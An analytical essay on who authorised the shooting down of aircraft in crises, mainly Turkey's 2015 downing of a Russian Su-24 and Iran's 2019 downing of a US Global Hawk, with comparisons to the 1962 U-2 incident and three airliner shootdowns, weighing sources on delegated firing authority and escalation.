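Turkey said it learned the jet's nationality only from Russia's announcements afterwards. Russia called that nonsense because the plane carried Russian markings. But a pilot 14 km away cannot read markings, and Syria's air force also flew Su-24s. Still, only Russia and Syria were likely to be bombing Turkmen positions that morning, and DW's *Turkish F-16s shoot down Russian warplane* (2015) reported that sources in the Turkish presidency were calling the jet Russian shortly after the incident.

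Whether Turkey knew the aircraft was Russian matters because Erdoğan soon said that Turkey would probably have acted differently had it known. If that is true, the shootdown was an odd hybrid of the two kinds of mistake in the threshold model. The pilot correctly identified a military aircraft coming from Syria, which was all the rule required. He did not have to establish whose it was, although the consequences of firing depended on little else. Davutoğlu had extended the rule to every nationality in October, so pilots no longer needed to find out the one fact that would have warned them. If the Turks did know the aircraft was Russian, they simply misjudged how Putin would react.

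### Who decided

The claim that the pilot acted alone dates from July 2016. TASS's *It was pilot's personal decision to down Russian warplane* (2016) reports that Deputy Prime Minister Mehmet Şimşek told journalists the pilot had taken the decision personally, under rules that delegate to the military the right to react. Yasin Aktay, deputy chairman of the ruling party, gave Russia's Sputnik agency a similar account, which Newsweek quoted. Aktay added that a pilot may choose not to shoot at an aircraft that has crossed the border only briefly. If so, the rules allowed the pilot to fire but did not require it, and the statement that Turkey applied its rules does not explain why he fired.

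Davutoğlu, by then out of office, said that he had given the order. He meant the general directive of 10 October, which did not concern any particular aircraft. His account fits with Şimşek's because Şimşek was applying that directive.

According to a report in the newspaper Hürriyet, the pilots informed senior officers before they fired. The report rests on one unnamed source and reached English readers through a Russian agency and then UNIAN's *Turkish pilots informed Air Force Commander before downing Russian Su-24*. The source said that pilots have full authority to respond to a threat while their commanders supervise them in real time. Within the five minutes, the pilots reportedly briefed the air force commander, General Abidin Ünal, and Lieutenant General Mehmet Şanver, who headed air and missile defence, and fired when they received no order to cancel.

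Staff Colonel Ali Durmuş gave a different account in court in August 2017. The Citizen's *Turkey Intentionally Shot Down a Russian Warplane in 2015, Court Documents Reveal* reports his testimony, citing the website Nordic Monitor. Durmuş said that pilots and controllers could decide for themselves to fire on Syrian aircraft, because Turkey wanted a quick reaction after losing its RF-4E. He said that only the air force commander, with Ankara's consent, could approve firing on Russian aircraft, because an experienced commander could better weigh Turkey's strategic and foreign policy interests. On the day of the shootdown, somebody telephoned Ünal about two Russian planes circling near the border. Ünal said to shoot them down if they crossed, and hung up. A few minutes later, a pilot shot one down on the controllers' orders.

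In both accounts, Ünal knew beforehand and could have prevented the shot. In Hürriyet's, the pilots would have fired if he had said nothing, whereas in Durmuş's they needed his approval. But even in Durmuş's account, Ünal gave that approval conditionally and minutes in advance, so for those few minutes he had delegated the decision to whoever was watching the border line on a screen.

There are good reasons to distrust Durmuş's account, or at least the outlet that published it. He received 79 life sentences in a coup trial, and his story places all the responsibility on a superior. Nordic Monitor, founded by the exiled Turkish journalist Abdullah Bozkurt, is a partisan source that campaigns against Erdoğan's government. It has described the 2012 reconnaissance flight as a false-flag operation by Turkish intelligence, and Middle East Forum's *Turkish Intel Agency MIT Responsible for 2015 Murder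 of Downed Russian Pilot* shows the tone. Nordic Monitor also published what it called a Turkish report to NATO as evidence that Erdoğan had authorised the shot. The Moscow Times could not verify that document, and the incriminating passage quoted from it is just Erdoğan's public announcement of June 2012.

Durmuş's testimony also contradicts what Turkey told the Russian ambassador in October, that pilots had standing orders regardless of nationality. Durmuş may have been wrong or lying, or he may have been describing rules that Davutoğlu's directive had already replaced, though in that case Ünal's permission would have been unnecessary. Turkey may also have exaggerated to the ambassador, claiming to have delegated an authority that it had kept. It would have had reason to do so if it wanted to deter Russia but did not trust a pilot with a decision that could start a crisis.

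Şimşek and Aktay had motives too. Part of the Turkish military attempted a coup on 15 July 2016, and the government blamed the followers of Fethullah Gülen, a cleric living in the United States. Within days Erdoğan announced the arrest of the two pilots. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish pilots who downed Russian jet detained*, he says nobody yet knew whether any link to Gülen had influenced the shot. But by the end of the month Daily Sabah (2016) was citing analysts who thought Gülen's movement had downed the jet to wreck relations with Russia. Turkey was repairing those relations at the time, so it was convenient to blame pilots who were already in prison. Doğru and Güçlüten note that nobody has confirmed the allegation. In November 2015 the same government had defended the shot as correct and lawful.

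In *An Unnecessary Crisis*, written within days of the event, the political scientist Henri Barkey doubted that Turkey would have left so important a decision to pilots or their controllers. He pointed out that the five minutes of radio calls gave the military ample time to consult politicians, and he suspected a deliberate choice by Erdoğan, who was angry about the Turkmens. Brookings' *Clash of the titans brings down a Russian jet* likewise traced the shot to Turkey's wider quarrel with Russia more than to the technical rule. Both argue from motive and opportunity, without direct evidence of an order. Still, the claim that the pilots acted alone is the hardest of the four to accept, because the people who made it badly needed it to be true and the directive required the unit that detected an intruder to tell the high command.

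### What the shot cost

The missile killed nobody. Both Russian airmen ejected, but Syrian rebels on the ground shot and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Colonel Oleg Peshkov, as he came down by parachute. Russia then lost a marine and a helicopter in a search-and-rescue mission (Spaulding, 2015, *Russia Security Update*). Falling debris wounded two people in Turkey. The man who fired the missile had no control over what the rebels did, but the pilot's death at their hands made the affair much harder for Putin to play down.

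Putin called the shootdown "a stab in the back" by accomplices of terrorists. Within four days he signed a decree that banned charter flights to Turkey, stopped Russian agencies from selling Turkish holidays and barred some Turkish imports. From January 2016 Russia restricted the employment of Turkish workers and ended visa-free travel. It also threatened to shelve the TurkStream gas pipeline.

Turkey had a lot to lose economically. About 4.5 million Russians visited in 2014, 12 per cent of its foreign visitors, according to the South China Morning Post. By July 2016 Turkey's exports to Russia had fallen to $484.6 million, which Hürriyet Daily News put at 61.5 per cent below the same period of 2015. That implies a loss of roughly $770 million, though Russia was in recession and some of that trade would have been lost anyway.

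The military consequences were mostly in Syria. Russia moved S-400 long-range air-defence missiles to its base at Khmeimim, about 50 km from the Turkish border, and stationed the cruiser *Moskva* off the coast with a naval version of the older S-300. It announced that fighters would escort its bombers and that it would shoot down anything that threatened them. Russia had answered Turkey's standing rule with one of its own. It then cut off contact between the two militaries, so each side was readier to fire and less able to ask the other what it was doing. Barkey considered the S-400 the most worrying response because it would hamper allied aircraft over Syria as well as Turkish ones. Russian aircraft also stepped up their attacks on the Turkmen rebels, presumably the opposite of what Turkey had wanted.

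NATO's ambassadors held an extraordinary meeting the same evening at Turkey's request. The secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, expressed solidarity with Turkey but, in NATO's statement, also stressed the importance of arrangements to avoid such incidents. Several allies complained that Turkey's strict rules of engagement kept them from flying enough patrols along the border, and Turkey relaxed the rules in late June 2016, according to Daily Sabah's *Ankara eases rules of engagement* (2016).

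In June 2016, after a seven-month break in relations, Erdoğan wrote to Putin to express deep sorrow over the shootdown. Moscow called the letter an apology, but Ankara avoided that description. Russia then lifted some of the trade sanctions and the limits on tourism but kept its visa requirement for Turks.

### Why it stopped short of fighting

No minutes of the Kremlin's discussions are public, so any explanation of its restraint is an inference from what Russia did and what it stood to lose. The South China Morning Post noted two days after the shootdown that Putin, though angry, had not raised the possibility of military reprisals against Turkey. The two foreign ministers spoke by telephone for an hour on 25 November, and both governments said they would not go to war. Turkey defended the shootdown but said it did not want to escalate.

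An attack on Turkish territory would have been an attack on a NATO member and risked bringing in the United States, which alone might have been enough to deter Russia. Trade was another reason for restraint. International Crisis Group noted that Turkey depended on Russia for two-thirds of its natural gas, and Barkey noted that Russia needed the foreign currency. Russia's sanctions barely touched gas and mainly targeted tomatoes, construction and beach holidays, where Turkey would suffer more than Russia.

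Russia could also hurt Turkey without firing at Turkish soldiers, by punishing Turkish exporters and bombing Turkey's clients in Syria. A government without such options, facing the same public anger over a dead pilot, might have been quicker to use its air force against Turkey. Uncertainty about what had happened may also have helped a little to limit escalation. Bronk read the early talk of ground fire as a sign that the Russian leadership wanted time to consider its response.

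Turkey did not fire when a Russian Su-34 crossed the border on 29 January 2016 after several warnings, this time in Russian as well as English. According to the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Press Release Regarding the Violation of Turkish airspace on 29 January 2016* (2016), Turkey protested and warned of serious consequences. It had not yet relaxed the rules of engagement, so either someone used discretion under them or someone senior had taken back the authority to fire.

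### One case as evidence

People have drawn opposite lessons from the shootdown. When three Russian MiG-31s spent twelve minutes in Estonian airspace in September 2025, Ukrinform's *Russia’s violation of Estonia airspace* cited the shootdown as a precedent and asked what was wrong with NATO's rules. Doğru and Güçlüten consider the shootdown lawful but think Turkey acted hastily and failed to foresee the political and economic results.

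There is little evidence on whether the rule deterred Russian flights. The announcement in October did not keep Russian jets away from the border in November, and the shootdown did not prevent the crossing in January. Only failures like these can be counted. If Russian commanders cancelled or rerouted flights because of the rule, Turkey's radar operators had no crossing to record.

The case shows that a NATO member can shoot down a Russian military aircraft without a war following. Turkey had allies, a large trade with Russia and an opponent already fighting in Syria. We cannot determine from a single event which of these mattered, whether luck also played a part, or how often such a shootdown would end without war.

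The shootdown is weakest as evidence about delegation, which is what people most often want it for. To show that standing authority caused the crisis, one would have to know that a minister or general would have refused permission if asked. Hürriyet's source said the general knew and let the shootdown go ahead, while Durmuş said the general was asked and agreed. If either account is right, keeping the authority at the general's level would have changed nothing. Delegation is to blame only if the pilots acted alone. Doğru and Güçlüten cite Beyazıt Karataş's argument that investigators could have learned more about the incident by examining the Turkish F-16, and they write that nobody had done so by 2022.

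## Iran's downing of a US Global Hawk in 2019

Before dawn on 20 June 2019, Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps shot down a US Global Hawk, an uncrewed surveillance aircraft, with a surface-to-air missile near the Strait of Hormuz. The Guards are a branch of the armed forces that answers to the supreme leader, then Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and not to Iran's elected government. About 24 hours later, the United States came close to bombing Iran in return, but President Donald Trump called off the attack. Turkish officials had disagreed about who decided to fire on the Su-24, whereas Iranian officials all claimed the downing of the Global Hawk as a success. Trump, however, suggested that Iran's leaders might not have ordered it.

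### Sanctions, tankers and drones

In 2018 Trump withdrew the United States from the 2015 agreement that had limited Iran's nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. His administration then reimposed sanctions in a campaign it called "maximum pressure". In spring 2019 it designated the Guards a terrorist organisation and tried to block Iran's oil sales. Until then, the Guards had mostly avoided direct confrontation with US forces, according to The New York Times' *Iranian Force Exults in Downing of U.S. Drone With a Feast* (2019). In early May the United States announced that it was sending an aircraft carrier and B-52 bombers to the region.

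Attackers damaged four tankers off the Emirati port of Fujairah on 12 May and two more in the Gulf of Oman on 13 June. The United States blamed Iran, which denied involvement. The Soufan Center (2019), a security research group, thought Khamenei believed that Iranian actions could make Trump ease the sanctions.

American drones had also come under fire earlier in June. The Iran Primer (2019), a website of the United States Institute of Peace, records that Yemen's Houthi rebels, whom Iran supports, shot down an American MQ-9 on 6 June. A week later Iran fired at another MQ-9, which was watching one of the damaged tankers, and missed. So by 20 June someone in Iran had already authorised or tolerated fire at American drones.

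The aircraft that Iran destroyed on 20 June was a US Navy RQ-4A Global Hawk. It was unarmed, had a wingspan of 131 feet (40 metres), wider than a Boeing 737's, and could fly at altitudes above 10 miles (16 km) for more than a day. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Iran Shoots Down U.S. Global Hawk Operating in International Airspace* (2019) describes its mission as reconnaissance over the Gulf of Oman after the tanker attacks.

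### Where the drone was

The two governments agree to the minute on when the missile struck, but disagree on where. Iran said it struck at 4:05 a.m. local time, which matches the 11:35 p.m. GMT given by US Central Command, as quoted by Seapower (2019). U.S. Air Forces Central Command (2019) put the aircraft 34 km from the nearest point on the Iranian coast, while Iran gave coordinates near Kouh-e Mobarak that it said were inside its airspace. Since territorial waters reach at most 22 km from the coast, the two positions must be at least 12 km apart. A Global Hawk cruising at about 570 km/h covers that distance in a little over a minute.

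The published evidence leans towards the American position. The War Zone's *Here’s Everything We Know About The U.S. Strikes On Iran* (2019) judged that the imagery released by the Pentagon supported it. Iran displayed pieces of the drone and said it had recovered them from its own waters, but gave no details of the recovery. Iran's ambassador to the United Nations, Majid Takht Ravanchi, argued that the location of the wreckage proved where the missile had struck. But pieces of an aircraft hit at high altitude can fall some way from where it was hit, and floating pieces can drift further.

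Iran's account is more useful for judging how much time its commanders had. In a letter reproduced by The Iran Primer (2019), Ravanchi traced the flight from take-off at 00:14, through the strait, east to the port of Chabahar and back, with its identification equipment switched off. But he told a radio interviewer the same day that Iran had noticed "all of a sudden" that the drone was entering its airspace. If the Guards tracked the whole flight as it happened, they had nearly four hours to consult others, though they may have reconstructed the route afterwards.

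General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force, said his men had warned the drone several times, the last time at 3:55. The missile struck ten minutes later. In that time a Global Hawk at cruising speed would fly about 95 km, and the battery could have telephoned a general in Tehran. The general would have had to decide before the drone reached the border, as the minister did in the opening example.

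Hajizadeh also said that Iran had spared a crewed American P-8 patrol aircraft with 35 people aboard, which he claimed had entered Iranian airspace too. American officials replied that the P-8 had stayed outside Iranian airspace and could not carry that many people. The War Zone suggested that he might have misspoken, and found that the P-8 had flown slightly closer to the coast than the drone, but still in international airspace.

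If Hajizadeh was right about the P-8, a rule that mentioned only the border would have allowed the battery to fire at either aircraft, and someone chose the unmanned one. The Washington Times (2019) quoted him as saying that Iran had "intended to send a message". But he first mentioned the P-8 publicly after the shot, when Iran had an interest in appearing restrained, so his statement is weak evidence of what the battery crew was thinking at 4:05.

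### Who gave the order in Iran

Around midday in Washington, Trump told reporters that he found it hard to believe the shot was intentional. He said someone "loose and stupid" might have fired, and imagined that "a general or somebody" had made a mistake. Lieutenant General Joseph Guastella, the American air commander in the region, instead described an attack meant to disrupt US surveillance (Fortune, 2019). Three days later Vice President Mike Pence was still saying that the administration was not convinced the highest levels had authorised the shot.

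Trump may have had some intelligence to support his guess. In The New York Times' *Urged to Launch an Attack, Trump Listened to the Skeptics* (2019), Jack Keane, a retired general close to the White House, said Trump had learned that Iranian leaders were "frustrated or furious" with the tactical commander who decided to fire. They reportedly included Qassim Suleimani, who led the Guards' operations abroad. Keane said it was unclear whether the commander had acted within his authority. Keane, who was not in the government, is the only public source for this assessment, and no agency released the underlying reports. Even if it is accurate, the leaders could have been angry with the commander for using authority they had given him.

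Iranian officials, however, publicly endorsed the downing. Hossein Salami, the Guards' commander, said the shot carried a clear message. President Hassan Rouhani, who was often at odds with the Guards, called it "a great job". The Jerusalem Post reported that Gholamali Rashid, head of the armed forces' central headquarters, praised the unit. A month later, a top adviser to Khamenei praised the downing, according to Israel Hayom's *Downing US drone, seizing UK tanker turning points in Muslims' struggle* (2019). Hajizadeh promised to respond in the same way to another violation. He also offered the Americans the excuse that Trump had offered Iran, saying that "a general or some operators" might have sent the drone into Iranian airspace.

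Leaders' praise for a successful shot is weak evidence of who authorised it. Once the missile had hit, Iranian leaders had good reason to claim the shootdown, whether or not anyone had asked them first. Turkish leaders likewise congratulated their armed forces after the MiG-23 shootdown in 2014, and we cannot infer from that who made the decision.

The New York Times obtained somewhat better evidence from five Iranians in or close to the Guards, including two senior serving members. They said the Guards had fired at the drone largely to prove they could hit it, because American officials had been mocking their missiles. According to one guest at a dinner that night, a preacher blessed "the commander who ordered the attack" and the men who carried it out. John Miller, a retired vice admiral who had commanded the US Fifth Fleet, was quoted in the newspaper rejecting the idea that a rogue officer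 was responsible and calling the shot well planned but "a miscalculation". These sources suggest that the order came from above the launcher crew, but they don't identify the commander, who could have been Hajizadeh himself or an officer in the south of the country.

The best evidence for standing authority comes from an interview in 2016, three years before the shootdown, in which Hajizadeh said that Iranian air-defence units received authorisation "ahead of time" for planned scenarios. He saw no sense in asking permission to fire at an incoming enemy aircraft. He gave the example of an Israeli Hermes drone near the nuclear site at Natanz, where the officer at the controls "saw, assessed, and struck" without asking him or the general staff. He said senior commanders would decide what followed the first reaction.

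The interview comes from the Washington Free Beacon's *Iranian Commander Bragged of Unilateral Authority to Shoot Down Planes*. The outlet is partisan and used a translation it had commissioned. Hajizadeh was boasting about how quickly his force could react, and he was describing an intruder near a nuclear site, not a flight along the coast before dawn. Still, he described standing authority quite precisely, and he commanded the force that fired in 2019. Iran's dispersed command in 2026 raises the same question of how far down the ranks such authority reached.

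The public record establishes neither a standing authority that covered this shot nor a specific order to take it. The shot could also have involved both. The Guards' leaders may have told their coastal batteries that week to shoot down the next American drone that entered Iranian airspace. The generals would then have made a specific decision, and the crew would have fired on delegated authority. That would fit the missed shot on 13 June, the sources' statements about proving a capability, and Hajizadeh's description of scenarios that commanders authorise beforehand. Nothing published confirms it, and it would not settle whether Khamenei knew.

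In the threshold model, the Guards probably identified the drone correctly, unless they were wrong about which side of the line it was on. They knew it was American and uncrewed. Any mistake was one of valuation. According to the guest, officers at the dinner were surprised by the anger in Washington because the United States had not retaliated when Iran captured an RQ-170 surveillance drone in 2011. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group did not believe they were surprised, given the recent American warnings.

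### The American decision

The missile struck at 7:35 in the evening, Washington time. The New York Times reconstructed most of the next day's meetings, and an Associated Press report carried by PBS supplies the time of the cancellation:

| Washington time | Time in Iran | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Wed 19 June, 7:35 p.m. | Thu, 4:05 a.m. | Missile hits the drone |
| Thu 20 June, 7 a.m. | Thu, 3:30 p.m. | Senior officials meet over breakfast |
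| 11 a.m. | Thu, 7:30 p.m. | They brief Trump on options for a strike |
| 3 p.m. | Thu, 11:30 p.m. | Trump consults congressional leaders |
| 7 p.m. | Fri, 3:30 a.m. | Officials hear that the strike is on |
| About 7:30 p.m. | Fri, 4 a.m. | Trump cancels |
| 9–10 p.m. | Fri, 5:30–6:30 a.m. | Planned time of the strike |

Officials had drawn up at least a dozen options earlier that month, after the tanker attacks. They narrowed these to at least two and settled on hitting three sites, with radars and missile batteries among the targets. Administration officials said the national security team unanimously favoured a response. Several military officials said General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had warned that a strike could endanger American forces and allies. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo supported a limited strike but stressed that the sanctions were already working.

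Trump also listened to people outside his administration. Senator Lindsey Graham urged him to consider a strike, while the television host Tucker Carlson had been privately warning him against war. At the afternoon meeting, Senator Chuck Schumer told him that he could "bumble" into a war, according to *‘How Many People Will Be Killed?’* (Lemire, Mascaro and Riechmann, 2019).

Trump's description of the cancellation does not easily fit the timetable. He wrote the next morning that the forces had been "cocked & loaded" and that he had stopped the strike ten minutes beforehand, after a general told him that 150 people would die. But if he cancelled at about 7:30, the strike was still at least an hour and a half away. He may have meant ten minutes before the aircraft took off, or he may have shortened the interval for effect. A senior official told The New York Times that planes were already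 in the air, but Trump told NBC that they were not and that he had never given final approval.

Accounts of the casualty estimate conflict too. An administration official said Pentagon lawyers had prepared it as a worst case, without allowing for fewer people being at the sites before dawn. The lawyers sent it to the White House counsel without clearing it with Dunford or the acting defence secretary, and White House lawyers took it to Trump. However, according to a press report reproduced by Small Wars Journal, Trump received the figure of up to 150 in a briefing earlier that day. Ron Elving of NPR, quoted by MPR News' *Bolton defends Trump's canceled Iran strike* (2019), also doubted that Trump first considered the deaths ten minutes before the attack. Trump may have heard the same estimate twice and given it more weight the second time, when he was about to become responsible for the deaths.

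He chose other responses. American newspapers reported two days later that, on the evening of the cancelled strike, US Cyber Command had attacked computer systems that the Guards used to control missile launches. On 24 June the administration imposed sanctions on Khamenei's office and on senior Guards commanders, including Hajizadeh. The day before, Pence had presented them as partly a response to the downing.

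### An empty aircraft

Trump said he cancelled the strike mainly because the drone had no crew. Around midday, hours before cancelling it, he had told reporters that a man or woman aboard would have made "a big, big difference", so he did not invent the reason afterwards to excuse a change of mind.

John Bolton, then national security adviser, wanted the strike and was furious when Trump called it off, which makes his account useful. In his memoir, as quoted in The Nation's *John Bolton Is a Terrorist in Pinstripes*, he recalls Trump complaining of "too many body bags" for an unmanned drone and repeating "not proportionate". Keane also thought that weighing deaths against a drone had decided the matter, and that the intelligence about the Iranian leadership's anger was a lesser factor.

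Earlier incidents involving American drones fit this explanation. The United States did not retaliate for the loss of an RQ-170 in 2011, and it launched no known strikes over the MQ-9 that the Houthis shot down in June 2019 or the one that Iran fired at and missed a week later. When a rocket killed an American contractor in Iraq that December, Trump bombed an Iranian-backed militia within two days and had Suleimani killed the following week. But the comparison is loose, because other attacks and a siege of the US embassy in Baghdad had also taken place before Suleimani was killed. Experiments on whether losing an uncrewed aircraft provokes less retaliation can hold these factors constant.

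Trump's advisers recommended a strike, and the armed forces prepared one, even though the drone had no crew. The lack of a crew mattered in combination with the estimate that the strike would kill 150 people. If the planners had offered him a radar station where nobody was expected to die, he could have ordered the strike and still called it proportionate. The lack of a crew also makes it easier to decide to fire the first shot. The Guards said they chose the drone for that reason, and if that is true, the lack of a crew helped cause the incident as well as contain it.

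### A day to decide

Trump cancelled the retaliatory strikes almost exactly 24 hours after the missile hit. In that time he heard from Dunford, Congress and Carlson, and received the report that Iranian leaders were angry with their own commander. He would have heard none of this if he had needed to respond within minutes.

But for most of the day, the US moved closer to a strike. Officials agreed on a response at the breakfast meeting, the options narrowed, the armed forces got ready, and after more than 23 hours of deliberation senior officials believed the attack was going ahead. Trump called it off in the last half hour or so, apparently because of an estimate that had not gone through the defence secretary or the country's top general. James Stavridis, a former NATO commander interviewed in WABE's *Trump Says Strike On Iran Was ‘Cocked And Loaded’*, could not think of another time when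 a president had pulled back such a decision. Having a day to decide made the reversal possible, but another president might have used the time to confirm the plan.

The United States could wait because the drone was already lost, no second attack was under way, and the batteries would still be there the next night. If the missile had hit a destroyer, with more on the way, the captain would have had to act in self-defence long before the breakfast meeting.

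Delay also gave Trump time to find a way out. Gordon, Rasmussen and Hughes (2019), in *U.S. and Iran Move Closer to Military Conflict After Downing of Drone*, observed that he appeared to defuse the crisis by suggesting that Tehran's top leaders had not approved the shot. President Johnson had made a similar assumption after the first Tonkin Gulf attack, and it had helped him too. Oddly, the assumption survived in 2019 even though Iran contradicted it. Salami and Hajizadeh claimed the shot within a day or so, yet on 23 June Pence was still questioning whether Iran's top leaders had authorised it. A government that wants to avoid retaliating can apparently go on doubting who was responsible even when the other side keeps claiming responsibility.

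### What a pre-set reply would have changed

Trump had kept the authority to respond, whoever fired the missile. If the US armed forces had instead held a standing order to destroy any battery that fired on an American aircraft, they could have struck soon after 4:05, before anybody had estimated the casualties or wondered whether Khamenei knew about the shot. Iran's batteries might then have fired at the attacking aircraft under their own standing rules. Neither government would have had a chance to stop and consider, even if each rule looked sensible on its own.

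Iran might also have treated even a small strike as the start of a war. Gholamreza Jalali, the head of its civil defence agency, later said that Washington had sent notice of a limited operation through intermediaries. Iran replied that it regarded every operation "as the beginning of a war", he said, according to The Algemeiner's *US Sent Message to Iran After Drone Downing, Warning of Limited Strike*. It is unclear whether Washington sent such a message. Iranian officials told Reuters that Trump had sent a warning through Oman along with a call for talks, while Pompeo denied that Trump had used Oman to call for talks. Iran had good reason to exaggerate its reply, since the threat could deter a strike only if Washington believed it.

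Restraint also had drawbacks. The New York Times reported that some Guards leaders concluded Trump was determined to avoid a fight, and Iran's military chief of staff, quoted by Crisis Group, credited the reversal to Iranian deterrence. Bolton warned that nobody had given Iran "a hunting license in the Middle East". By Schelling's argument, a standing order to retaliate might have deterred the shot, provided that the Guards knew about the order and believed it. Trump's way of deciding could not give them that certainty, and after 20 June they had one more reason to expect that shooting down a drone would not bring an airstrike. Hajizadeh had promised to repeat the response, and in May 2026 the Guards said they had fired at another RQ-4, according to Naharnet's *Iran Guards say 'downed' US drone entering airspace* (2026).

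## Six other engagements compared

Turkey's pilot and Iran's battery each hit the kind of aircraft they meant to hit. In four of six other well-known engagements, the people who fired misidentified the target. In at least three of the six, somebody fired without authority.

### The U-2 over Cuba, 1962

On 27 October 1962, while the United States was demanding that the Soviet Union remove its nuclear missiles from Cuba, a Soviet battery shot down an American U-2 spy plane over the island and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. The officers responsible knew what the plane was and had plenty of time. The Soviet defence minister, Malinovsky (1962), reported in *Note, R. Malinovsky to Comrade N.S. Khruschev* that the plane entered Cuban airspace at 17:00 Moscow time and was destroyed at 18:20.

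Two deputies decided to fire without their commander's approval. According to HistoryNet, General Stepan Grechko, the deputy commander of air defences, and General Leonid Garbuz, deputy commander of the Soviet forces in Cuba, were tracking the aircraft from a command centre in Havana. Grechko said their "guest" had been circling for more than an hour and proposed shooting it down. They sought approval from their commander, General Issa Pliyev, but an aide said by telephone that he was unavailable. Pliyev had kidney disease and may have been too ill to talk.

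The day before, Pliyev had told Moscow that his forces would use their air defences if the Americans attacked, but the plane was taking photographs, not attacking. Cuban gunners fired on low-flying American reconnaissance planes on the day of the shootdown (National Security Archive, 2022), so the generals may have thought the fighting had already begun. In his note to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, Malinovsky gave a simpler motive, which was to stop the Americans getting their pictures. He did not mention that Pliyev had not approved the shot.

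Malinovsky objected mainly to the timing. He told Pliyev, code-named PAVLOV, that the shot had been "too hasty", because an agreement to avert an attack on Cuba was emerging (*Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV*, 1962). In the threshold model, the crisis cost *K* was close to its highest possible value that Saturday, and two generals in Havana could not know how near their government was to a deal. By the next evening Malinovsky had forbidden Pliyev to use S-75 missiles, the type that hit the U-2, and told him to ground his fighters.

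Several days earlier, President John F. Kennedy had agreed to retaliate immediately if a missile brought down a U-2. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, now reminded him of this standing plan, according to History News Network. Taylor wanted to attack the missile site the next day, the Council on Foreign Relations reports. Kennedy hesitated and said he would like to find out whether Havana was claiming the shot.

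The Joint Chiefs were also recommending a major air strike on the Monday and an invasion seven days later. A meeting summary in the JFK Library shows that Kennedy put off any decision about returning fire until he knew whether the next day's flights had drawn more fire. He did decide that American fighters would attack any MiG fighters that attacked the reconnaissance planes, as Bundy noted in *NSC Executive Committee record of action, October 27*. The next morning Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles, so Kennedy never had to decide whether to return fire.

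### Three airliners

Korean Air Lines flight 007 left Anchorage for Seoul on 31 August 1983 and drifted hundreds of kilometres off course, over Kamchatka and then Sakhalin, two heavily defended parts of the Soviet Far East. The UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) concluded in 1993 that the crew had probably left the autopilot holding a fixed heading and failed to notice. Nearly two hours after the Boeing 747 first entered Soviet airspace, a Soviet Su-15 fighter shot it down, killing all 269 people aboard.

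Soviet law allowed border forces to use weapons against intruders they could not stop any other way, but officers on the ground controlled the fighter and gave the order. Transcripts that Russia handed to ICAO show one of them, General Anatoly Kornukov, preparing to attack while his superior, General Valery Kamensky, said they should first find out whether the aircraft was civilian. Kornukov dismissed the idea because the aircraft had already flown over Kamchatka without identifying itself. An American RC-135 spy plane had been flying off Kamchatka that night, and the commanders assumed they were tracking it.

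The pilot, Gennady Osipovich, fired 243 armour-piercing cannon rounds as a warning, but they had no tracer, so the airliner's crew probably never saw them. Osipovich said years later that he had seen two rows of windows and recognised the aircraft as a civilian type, but had not told his controllers because they did not ask. Keeping the decision on the ground did harm in this case because the officers who made it knew less about the target than the pilot did.

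The Soviet government took five days to admit the shootdown and then insisted that the flight had been spying. President Ronald Reagan called the shootdown a massacre and kept the Soviet airline Aeroflot out of the United States, but he did not break off the arms-control talks in Geneva. The most durable result came the following year, when states added a ban on using weapons against civil aircraft to the Chicago Convention.

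The United States provides the clearest example of standing authority among the six. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The Stark's captain had not fired at the jet. The United States then loosened its rules of engagement and stressed that captains did not have to wait to be hit before firing. In the threshold model, the Navy had raised its estimate of *L*, the loss from wrongly holding fire. If a captain puts the harm of a wrongful shot at 1 and *L* rises from 9 to 19, the probability of a hostile contact at which the captain should fire falls from 10 per cent to 5 per cent.

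On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later the ship's captain, Will Rogers, fired two missiles at the plane, killing all 290 people on board.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, found that the crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship, although the ship's recorded data showed it climbing. A sailor had looked for the flight in an airline timetable and missed it, partly because it was running late. The crew sent most of its warnings on a military distress frequency that airline pilots do not monitor. Fogarty concluded that the Aegis combat system had supplied accurate data, and that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to misread it.

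Rogers did find time to tell the admiral in charge of the Middle East task force that he intended to fire, and the admiral agreed but said to warn the aircraft first. The admiral could hardly have caught the mistake, because he was relying on reports from the Vincennes's crew about the contact. Keeping authority at a higher level helps only if the people there have better information or different priorities, and the admiral had little chance to use either.

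Iran did not retaliate openly. Two weeks later it accepted a ceasefire in its long war with Iraq, and some historians think the shootdown contributed to that decision by persuading Iranian leaders that the United States was about to join the war on Iraq's side. In a 1996 settlement, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims.

Thirty-two years later an Iranian crew made a similar mistake. In the early hours of 8 January 2020 Iran fired ballistic missiles at American troops in Iraq to avenge Suleimani. Its air defence crews expected a counterattack, but Iran left its airspace open to civil traffic. Shortly after six that morning, Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 took off from Tehran for Kyiv, and within three minutes a mobile Revolutionary Guards battery fired a missile at it. The battery then fired a second missile, and all 176 people aboard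 died.

Iran's accident investigators reported in 2021 that the crew had moved the battery and failed to realign its radar, which was out by more than 100 degrees. An airliner climbing away from Tehran therefore looked to the operator like something flying towards the city. He tried to report the contact to a coordination centre, but the message did not get through. Under the battery's procedures, he had no authority to fire if he could not reach the centre, but he fired less than a minute after detecting the aircraft.

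In 2021, a Canadian government team found no evidence that anyone had planned to destroy an airliner, but it held senior Iranian officials responsible for leaving the airspace open and for the failures that followed. Hajizadeh, the general who had celebrated the shootdown of the Global Hawk seven months before the airliner was hit, accepted responsibility and said the operator had ten seconds to decide.

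Iran denied the shootdown for three days before admitting it, and people then protested in several Iranian cities. An Iranian court later sent the battery's commander to prison. Ukraine, Canada, Sweden and Britain, which had all lost citizens or residents, pursued Iran through legal channels without threatening force, and in 2023 they took it to the International Court of Justice.

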